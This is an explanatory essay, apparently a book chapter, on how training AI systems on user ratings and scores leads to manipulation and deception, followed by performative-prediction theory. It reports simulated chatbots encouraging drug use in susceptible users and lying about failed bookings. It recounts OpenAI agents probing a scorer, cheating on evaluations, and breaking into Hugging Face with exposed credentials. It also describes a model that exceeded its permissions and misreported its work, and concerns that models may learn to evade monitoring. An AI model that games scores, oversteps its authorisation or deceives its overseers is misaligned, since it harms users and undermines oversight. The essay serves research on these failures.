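Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are cheaper, and they come from the people the company wants to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on user ratings could do to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

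The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed out of the user's sight. In the third setting, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the dangers of risky choices and agreeing with extreme opinions.

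Most of this required no planning. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the chatbot gained by fitting a desire the user already had, which is learning in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense. The setting with risky choices did involve steering, because the chatbot gained by changing what the user did. The simulated user acted on the advice, enjoyed the result and rated the next reply more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic.

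In another version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice and only a few rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Short background notes hinted at which kind of user the chatbot was talking to, for example by implying that the user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the smallest share reported, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and advise the rest properly. This also happened when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the chatbot needed only some way to distinguish them.

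A system can raise its average score by treating even a small susceptible minority differently. Suppose susceptible users score encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone averages −0.96 and giving everyone good advice averages +0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest good advice averages +1. That is only 0.04 higher than giving everyone good advice, which a manager might not notice, but the susceptible group's score rises from −1 to +1.

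One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm in general. Even when every user was susceptible, training often left the scores unchanged, and when 2 per cent were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model.

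The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

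The 2 per cent figure is the size of a group that a model can learn to target through this training method, not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. The researchers simulated the users, writing instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, and ran no tests with real people. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Flattery has reached real users, as in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but the targeting of a small group has been shown only in the laboratory.

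### Writers that compete for an audience

The chatbots in that study had no competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou (2025) made language models compete for sales, votes and attention. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

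For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different written biographies, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to that message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms.

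Training made the messages more popular, and in nine of ten combinations of model and harm it also made the harm more frequent. In a pitch for a watch case, for example, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it claimed the case was made of soft silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model changed the death toll from the reported "at least 78" to 80.

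The abstract summarises the results in pairs. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These percentages are easy to misread. The gains are points above an even split in head-to-head choices, so "7.5 per cent" means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. The harms are relative increases, mostly from low starting rates:

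| Harm | Model and training | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
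| Disinformation in posts | Llama, text feedback | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about one more misleading pitch in every 300. It is also unreliable, because it comes entirely from one of the three runs in which GPT-4o checked each model's pitches. In the other two, the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. The disinformation result for Qwen is much more reliable, with about three more false posts per hundred and almost no variation between runs.

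Two of the pairs also combine results from different training runs, and only the social media figures come from a single model. The 6.3 per cent sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, not 14.0. In the elections pair, the vote gain comes from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

In the most informative exception, training made Llama's posts more popular while disinformation fell, so a model can win this audience without inventing more. One possible explanation for the other cases is that the audience likes specific details, and a model that learns to supply them will sometimes make them up. Either way, the score didn't penalise false details. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, truth was an attribute missing from the proxy, but their theorem also requires truth and popularity to compete,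 which they didn't always do.

### How far can simulated audiences be trusted?

El and Zou tested one of their sales models on people. Its pitches had beaten an even split by 5.9 points in simulation, and they beat it by 6.2 points with human raters. The simulated audience was therefore a good guide to what people find appealing, at least for that model. The test does not show how buyers would respond after discovering that the watch case was not silicone. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

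The results also depend on how the researchers describe the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with randomly generated ages, incomes and other demographic details, the trained models won by at least as much on average as before. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by averages of 19.3 and 18.0 per cent. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The claim that competition makes models more populist is therefore better supported than the claim that it makes them spread more disinformation.

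Some developers already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected their job because of the election content. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Do people come to want more of it?

The simulated audiences had fixed tastes, so researchers have to study people to find out whether a writing system can also increase the demand for what it writes. The evidence so far concerns assistants that flatter or befriend their users.

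Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than the humans did, including in cases that involved deception or illegality. The article reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study describes two experiments about conflicts with other people. In one, 804 participants read an imagined dispute and an AI reply that either supported the person in the wrong or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter or not. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right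 than the other group did, and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, at about 2.0 and 1.5 points.

In both experiments participants rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on such ratings would therefore push its model towards flattery. But participants reported this willingness after one exchange, and people who like a flattering assistant at first may tire of it later.

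Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. A multiplier from −1 to +1 set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. At the high end it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At the low end it was cold and formal.

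The study distinguishes between liking (the pleasure people get from something) and wanting (their drive to continue it). The two usually go together, but in dependence people may want something more while liking it less. Users rated how engaging the chatbot was on a 100-point scale. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones.

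Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. At the end of the month, people who had used these versions were also 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial interest. In a separate study of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

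The extra attachment brought no measurable benefit. The difference in emotional health between the two groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a benefit large enough to matter in practice is unlikely. The difference in social health was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful either.

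Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants became sadder at parting while their liking fell. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one for every 11 if the relationship-seeking group also discussed emotional topics and the other group discussed politics.

The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot's appeal faded. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so some sadness is unsurprising. The researchers also offered participants extra time to say goodbye, and 44 per cent took it, but the average rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The main comparisons are also with chatbots that the researchers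 had made colder than usual, which may explain some of each difference.

A company that chose between assistants by testing first impressions would greatly overestimate how much users like a relationship-seeking version in the long run. A month-long test would correct much of this error, but the same version would still win because it remained slightly more engaging and its users wanted more companionship. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a multiplier of about 0.5 and fell at the maximum, so making the assistant as warm as possible would not produce the best results. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved as if its multiplier were 0.28, so moderately warmer models would probably be more popular.

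Users may not correct for this themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. Participants readily noticed blatant tactics such as false authority, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. Most resisted a tactic once they thought it was deceptive, while a smaller group accepted or preferred it because it was comforting or entertaining. A sample of 34 is too small to establish how common each reaction is.

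Cheng's and Kirk's teams set the assistant's flattery and warmth themselves and did not let it learn from users' reactions. Their experiments therefore show that an assistant can change what people want, but not that training on engagement would lead an assistant to do so. Williams and colleagues let the model learn but simulated the users. No published experiment has yet combined a model that learns from users' reactions with real users, and doing so with vulnerable people would be hard to justify ethically.

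### A pipeline that rewrites its own rules

*An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a small business publishing project in which a system does learn from real readers. The system, a set of AI agents and scripts, produced 26 guides to software tools between March and July 2026. It advertised them in social media posts and scored each post as reactions plus three times comments plus twice shares. Twice a week, an automated analysis of the scores rewrote a strategy file, which the system had to read before it chose topics or wrote anything. The file listed active rules, as well as discarded ideas that the system could not try again.

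One rule made contrarian openings the default after they scored 1.83 times the average in the first analysis period. Another required the first sentence to be about the reader or the tool, never the author. An earlier preference for personal stories was withdrawn after the analysis showed they had become the worst performers.

The evidence behind the rules is thin. The 18 posts that asked readers to comment a keyword in exchange for the guide averaged 314.1 points, while the 2 that did not averaged 182.5. If one of those two had scored 263 points more, about the score of a typical post, the gap would have closed. The comparison is also close to circular, because asking for comments produces comments and the score counts each comment three times. Comments accounted for 5,133 of the most successful post's 5,670 points.

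The rules did not visibly improve the measure either. The average score fell by 33 per cent between the two analysis periods, and the score for contrarian openings fell from 817 points to 387.5. Hernandez and colleagues cannot tell whether scores fell because the audience had tired of the posts, the platform was showing them to fewer people or the topics were worse. They also did not measure whether anyone learned from the guides, although that was the stated purpose.

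The design does limit how much the score can shape the system's behaviour. Writers must trace factual claims to official documentation, even when a rumour is popular, and a person approves each outline and finished guide. The operator can also read the rules in the strategy file and delete any of them. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had learned something equivalent to a rule, to encourage users who would reward encouragement, but it was spread across billions of network weights, and no operator could have found it by reading them.

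## How can a score lead an AI agent outside its task?

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could raise their ratings only through what they wrote to a user, and a ranking model can only reorder a list. An AI agent can run code, edit files, search the web and send requests to other computers, so it may be able to read or rewrite the test that scores its work, or look for somebody else's answers. A diagram like those Everitt and colleagues draw would have many more arrows leading out of the agent's decisions.

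An agent built on a language model can also find a new way to raise its score in the middle of a task. The model has learned from a great deal of text about test scripts, passwords and servers, so the agent can work out that one of these might help, try it, and try another if that fails. A recommender, by contrast, has to produce a higher-scoring behaviour by chance before training can strengthen it.

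Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Money, computing power, information and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that plans well has a reason to seek them even if they aren't in its instructions.

The argument's main limit is that it applies only when extra access would help the agent reach its goal. An agent told to rename ten files and stop gains nothing from a second computer. But if an agent can't finish its task by permitted means and still has plenty of computing budget left, almost any new access might help.

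### Do agents keep to the goal they were given?

Under instrumental convergence, an agent's goal stays the same while the agent looks for means to achieve it. Language-model agents can also drift from their goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, tested four models on managing a simulated share portfolio. Goal drift here means a departure from the instructions during a single run. The model's weights don't change during the run, but its context does. The context is the record of instructions, messages and earlier actions that the model processes before each step.

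The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, and every share served either that goal or a competing one, such as minimising carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of rival funds doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never an order to change its goal. The drift score was

GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_e is the fraction of the available budget that the agent put into shares serving its goal, and φ_b is the same fraction in a run without pressure. If an agent invests 80 per cent correctly when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, it scores 0.2. The researchers counted any change in the other direction as zero.

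When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. When they added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other, drift nearly disappeared. The high drift scores may be partly due to vague instructions. A human manager told to maximise profit might also reconsider after enough complaints from the fund's own stakeholders.

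### When a means becomes an end

Intrinsification occurs when a system starts to pursue a means as an end. For example, a system that needs money for some purpose might go on pursuing money for its own sake. To look for early signs of this, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters as a step towards cutting emissions, then to switch back and sell the high-emission shares.

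Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. It was worst in GPT-4o mini, which often misstated its goal when asked at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, with stakeholders also pressing for profit, it kept many of the old shares, scoring 0.72 out of 1 for failing to sell. The abstract describes its adherence in the hardest setting as nearly perfect, which is true only of its purchases.

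Arike and colleagues think the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, but call the evidence for this suggestive. When the researchers erased the context at the switch but left the portfolio as it was, a longer profit phase no longer led to more drift. Filling the context with one repeated token (a word or fragment of a word) caused much less drift than real trading had. The agents had probably not come to value profit. A habit that disappears with the record of past actions is a much weaker form of intrinsification than a lasting change in what a system pursues.

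*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift over 30 quarters. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

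In the switching test, several models that took over after a long temporary phase identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, and early results from a simulated emergency room suggest that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting. Still, companies increasingly have agents continue each other's work, and an agent that resists pressure from people may be less resistant to another agent's record.

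### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in these experiments had no score to gain by drifting from their instructions. But in July 2026, agents at OpenAI left their task because they were trying to pass a test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

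In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a given flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during it.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a shared internal system, where other agents found it. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds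 of agents spent the following days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The attack began the next day, and about 700 agents took part. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

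In July, The Decoder, a technology news site, described the agents' purpose as stealing solutions to the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the scorer worked. METR used AI models to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was labelled the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not check the labels in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

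The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they already had, and the attack could not have raised their scores. They made the same kind of mistake as the YouTube creators who shortened their videos because they misunderstood the ranking. The four premises for widening scope explain how training comes to favour a route that raises the score, but an agent that reasons about its score can also take a route that doesn't, as long as it expects a gain.

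Pursuing a higher score does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own task and began collecting access and credentials for the group. This looks more like intrinsification than anything in the trading experiments, but the agents may have adopted each other's goals, much as models inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. One agent concluded that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, then did it anyway after another agent told it to. A few others read the messages and refused to take part.

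### Better at finishing, worse at stopping

An agent can also exploit its scorer without leaving the test environment, which makes its abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that later played a minor part in the Hugging Face attack. This measure is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

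If attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, which is METR's normal method, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure also partly measures the model's willingness to cheat, since an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

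In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions.

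The two changes could have a common cause. If a training score depends on finished tasks but not on permissions, an agent may learn to work around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle. OpenAI has not established that this happened and says it will investigate what caused the regression.

The UK's AI Security Institute had already seen similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that the attack was out of scope before carrying it out. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have recognised the simulation. The figures also depend on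 skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail.

### Was this drift, or behaviour that training had favoured?

The same model can behave very differently in different settings. The July attack took only a few days, and much of what changed in that time was the agents' context. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that the public version of ChatGPT uses.

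But the agents were using these methods before the test. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also shared information with each other without permission more often as training went on, and had left each other notes as early as 12 May. OpenAI thinks this sharing grew out of training on tasks where agents were supposed to cooperate.

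The most likely explanation is that training made the agents more inclined to probe and cooperate, and the impossible tasks and the message board then directed this behaviour at Hugging Face. The months of training resemble objective drift, since the agents' behaviour moved further from what OpenAI intended under scoring that OpenAI had set. The attack is better described as the result of that training combined with an unusual setting. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. To separate the two influences, researchers could give the same impossible tasks to versions of the model from before and after the rise in probing, with and without the message board.

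### Could misalignment build up from one model to the next?

Suppose each new model learns some bad habits from flawed scores, and its developers train away the ones they notice. The habits that are hard to notice remain. If each model builds on the last, or if developers reuse the same training tasks, these hidden habits could accumulate while the visible ones become rarer. METR raised a version of this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade the monitoring.

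METR nonetheless found the model's open misconduct reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. OpenAI also avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning, so they are under less pressure to hide their intentions there. Developers can also correct habits they have created. OpenAI is adding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and it caught GPT-6.1 Astra's problems before release. Training the next model from scratch should also remove quirks that arose by chance.

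The Hugging Face incident makes a low rate of detected misconduct less reassuring. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents in OpenAI's research environment gained administrator access to an internal system. An OpenAI team had seen signs of the message board in late May, but the people who handled the security response in early July did not know how significant it was. The company's monitors of written reasoning were not running on the July tests. A low rate can therefore mean that a model behaves well, that it hides its misconduct, or that nobody was monitoring the runs in which the misconduct happened.

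## Why can the system look accurate throughout?

A recommender's low error rate can be as ambiguous as a low count of detected misconduct. When its predictions match what people watch, the model may have learned what they like, or people may be watching whatever it recommends. The records can look identical in both cases.

### Ten minutes, eight of them from the ranking

In Hardt's watch-time model, suppose that the part of a video's watch time that is independent of the model is 2 minutes and that β, the feedback coefficient, is 0.8. The first model learned from a period with no ranking, so it predicts 2 minutes. Once the platform ranks by that prediction, people watch for 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 minutes. The retrained model predicts 3.6 minutes, and the cycle continues:

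| Round | Prediction | Average watch time | Error | Minutes due to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.88 | 1.28 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 4.88 | 5.90 | 1.02 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 5.90 | 6.72 | 0.82 | 4.72 |
| 11 | 9.14 | 9.31 | 0.17 | 7.31 |
| Limit | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |

Watch time rises from 3.6 minutes to 10, while the error (the gap between the prediction and the average) falls to zero. The video hasn't changed, and 8 of the 10 minutes come from its prominence, but a manager would see a popular video and an excellent model. The early errors are the only sign that prominence is raising watch time, and an engineer could easily attribute them to a new model still learning.

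### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used the distribution map D(θ) to define two kinds of good model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to its own data:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after deployment, when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

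In the first line the audience stays the same while the candidates vary, and in the second the audience changes with the candidate.

An example that Perdomo and colleagues describe as a biased coin shows the difference. Suppose that, without any influence from the model, 70 per cent of one group of viewers would click on a video, and 30 per cent of a second, equally large group would. Each prediction then moves its group's click rate further from 50 per cent, by a quarter of the gap between the prediction and 50. The stable model predicts about 77 and 23 per cent, and the actual rates match. The optimal model predicts 90 and 10 per cent, but the actual rates are 80 and 20.

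The optimal model is wrong by ten percentage points about both groups, yet its average squared error is 0.170, lower than the stable model's 0.179. Its exaggerated predictions have made each group's behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. "Optimal" means only that the error is as low as possible, and here the model achieves this partly by steering people. An engineer who examined each model's data would conclude that the optimal model should predict 80% and 20%, and that the stable model needs no correction.

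Engineers typically test a model by collecting recent data, fitting the best model they can, and checking whether it beats the one in use. A stable model passes this test by definition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. More data of the same kind would not help. In the watch-time example, a video with 10 independent minutes and no feedback would also have a prediction and an average of 10, so no number of viewings under the settled ranking could distinguish the two cases.

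Optimality is much harder to check than stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is a property of a single model, whereas proving a model optimal requires comparing it with every alternative on the data each alternative would produce. A platform has data only from the models it has used.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak and the loss function, which measures how bad each error is, is well behaved. When the influence is stronger, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the available model with the highest error after deployment, and that model would still pass the engineers' test.

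### When does retraining settle?

Retraining has to reach a stable model before any of this applies. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will, from any starting model, under four conditions:

- **Gradual influence:** The distribution map is ε-sensitive, so a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.
- **A curved loss:** On any fixed data, the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, so there is one best model and the error rises quickly on either side of it.
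- **A smooth loss:** Small changes in the model or the data change the slope of the loss by at most L times as much.
- **Weak influence:** ε is less than γ/L, so the data move too little to undo the progress made by retraining.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. For the single video, ε is 0.8 and both γ and L are 2, so the factor is 0.8. The errors in the table shrink by this same factor each round.

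If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A traffic app would behave like this if drivers avoided a road whenever the app gave at least a 50 per cent chance of a jam. After retraining on data with no jams, the app would predict none. Drivers would then return and cause a jam, so the next version would predict a jam for certain. Everyone would notice the problem because every forecast would be wrong.

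*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the restrictions on the model's influence "patently false in practice". Doctors, for example, often treat a patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. Similarly, if a home page has room for ten videos, a tiny change in a video's score can move it from eleventh place to tenth and onto the page. Finding a single stable model may also be impractical when influence is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that just past the limit in the fourth condition, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

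Engineers can build a system that fits its own data very well even if it strongly influences people. Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of models can be stable however predictions affect the data, as long as the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). In the traffic example, an app could choose at random between forecasts just below and just above 50 per cent. Jams would occur about half the time, and no single forecast would fit the combined record noticeably better. Their method finds such a mixture with relatively few deployments, which matters because a large platform may release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

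### Measuring the feedback

The settled model's records cannot expose the feedback, but earlier models can. In the table, the prediction rises by 1.6, then by 1.28, then by 1.02, and each rise is 0.8 times the previous one. Hardt proves that this ratio equals the feedback coefficient. Three successive models are enough to calculate it:

feedback coefficient = (4.88 − 3.60) / (3.60 − 2.00) = 0.8

independent part = 3.60 − 0.8 × 2.00 = 2 minutes

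An engineer could do this after the second retraining, when the prediction is still less than half of its final value. Once the predictions stop changing, both differences are zero, so the ratio is undefined. A platform that kept only its latest model would no longer have the evidence.

The calculation assumes that watch time changes linearly with the prediction, that each retraining fits the averages exactly, and that the independent part and the coefficient stay the same from round to round. The coefficient may differ between videos, but then the engineer has to calculate it for each one.

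The method fails if tastes change for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Suppose the ranking has no effect, but the video is becoming fashionable and its independent watch time rises from 2 minutes to 3.6 and then 4.88. The predictions would be the same as in the table, and the engineer would wrongly find a feedback coefficient of 0.8. The estimate can also be wrong when the feedback is real. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8, but the independent part shifts by half a minute before the second retraining, perhaps because of a school holiday. If it falls from 2 minutes to 1.5, the third prediction is 4.38 and the estimated coefficient is 0.49. If it rises to 2.5, the estimate is 1.11, which would mean that watch time should grow without limit.

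The same problem arises if the feedback itself changes, for example if a redesigned home page makes the top positions more prominent. Real platforms also have limited data, so every average contains some noise. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) finds that standard estimates that treat each round separately can understate this uncertainty when feedback is strong, even after the model has nearly settled.

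### Regularisation as a brake

Hardt's main result is more reassuring. If the feedback coefficient is the same for every video, retraining inflates all the predictions by the same factor, so the videos stay in the right order. With a coefficient of 0.8, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a video with 2 independent minutes settles at 10 and a video with 1 settles at 5.

If the feedback coefficient is 1 or more, ordinary retraining does not settle. At 1.5, predictions for the first video would go from 2 minutes to 5, 9.5 and 16.25, and keep rising. Hardt shows that regularisation can stop this. Engineers normally use regularisation, a penalty on large parameters or predictions, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty is δ times the square of each prediction, which divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if δ is larger than the feedback coefficient minus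 1. With δ at 1, the first video's prediction settles at 4 minutes and the second's at 2, so the videos are again ranked in the right order.

The penalty makes the model look less accurate. People watch the first video for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, twice the predicted 4, and the gap never closes. A manager who judged the model by its error would want to remove the penalty, even though the penalty is what restrains the system.

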